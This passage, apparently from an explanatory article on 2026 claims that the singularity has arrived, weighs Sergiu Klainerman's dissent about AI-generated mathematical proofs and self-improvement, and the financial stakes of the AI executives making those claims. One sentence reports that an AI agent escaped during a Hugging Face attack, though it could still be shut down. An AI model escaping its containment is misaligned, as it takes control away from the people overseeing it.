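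By Kurzweil's criterion, the claims of 2026 are 19 years early. He expects people to merge with machines and become a billion times more intelligent by 2045, and nobody has done so yet. He predicts human-level AI by 2029, but only as a stage on the way to the singularity.

### Dissent and interest

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who works on the stability of black holes, gives the most detailed dissent. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, October 2026), he accepted that many of the AI proofs were correct but denied that they showed that a singularity was under way.

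Klainerman argues that proving theorems is not the main purpose of mathematics. In the 1820s Niels Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, by studying the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's idea transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI has so far shown Abel's kind of ability but not Galois's. AI systems work towards goals that people set, such as predicting the next word, and he asks what such goal could ever have led to calculus or quantum mechanics.

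The question is easier to answer than it sounds, because evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, and they still invented calculus. Clark also says that in many cases AI supplied the core insight behind a proof, which is more than a search through existing methods. Klainerman's distinction still suggests a good test. The case for machine invention will be much stronger if mathematicians or other AI systems build new theories on ideas first found in these proofs. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this year, predicted in July that within a few years AI would propose insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible because it discourages young mathematicians, but that isn't evidence against it.

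Klainerman's argument about self-improvement is stronger. He compares it with attempts to create life in the laboratory. Chemists can make many of the parts of a cell, but after seventy years they still can't get the parts to sustain one another. AI systems can improve their own code and some of the algorithms used to train them, but people still direct the process. A self-sustaining loop would need only power, computers and data. An intelligence explosion that leaves people behind depends on such a loop, but Clark's claim doesn't, because people working with AI could also make science move too fast to follow.

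Brian Jackson, of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, made a related objection to the claims that followed the Hugging Face attack. The agent had escaped, but it was still pursuing a task that people had given it, and OpenAI could shut it down. Jackson would expect a singularity to involve machines that set their own goals and keep themselves running.

Nearly everyone who has announced the singularity has money at stake. Musk, Altman, Clark and Hassabis all help to run companies that sell AI and need enormous investment. Stripe earns fees from the new businesses that the Collisons described to their investors. Clark openly calls himself both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people making it happen.

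A financial motive, like the fear of death, doesn't make a belief false, but it is a good reason to prefer evidence that outsiders can check. Mathematicians can check the proofs line by line, whoever paid for them, but outsiders can't check how much of Anthropic's extra code was useful or how many of Stripe's new customers would have started a business without AI.
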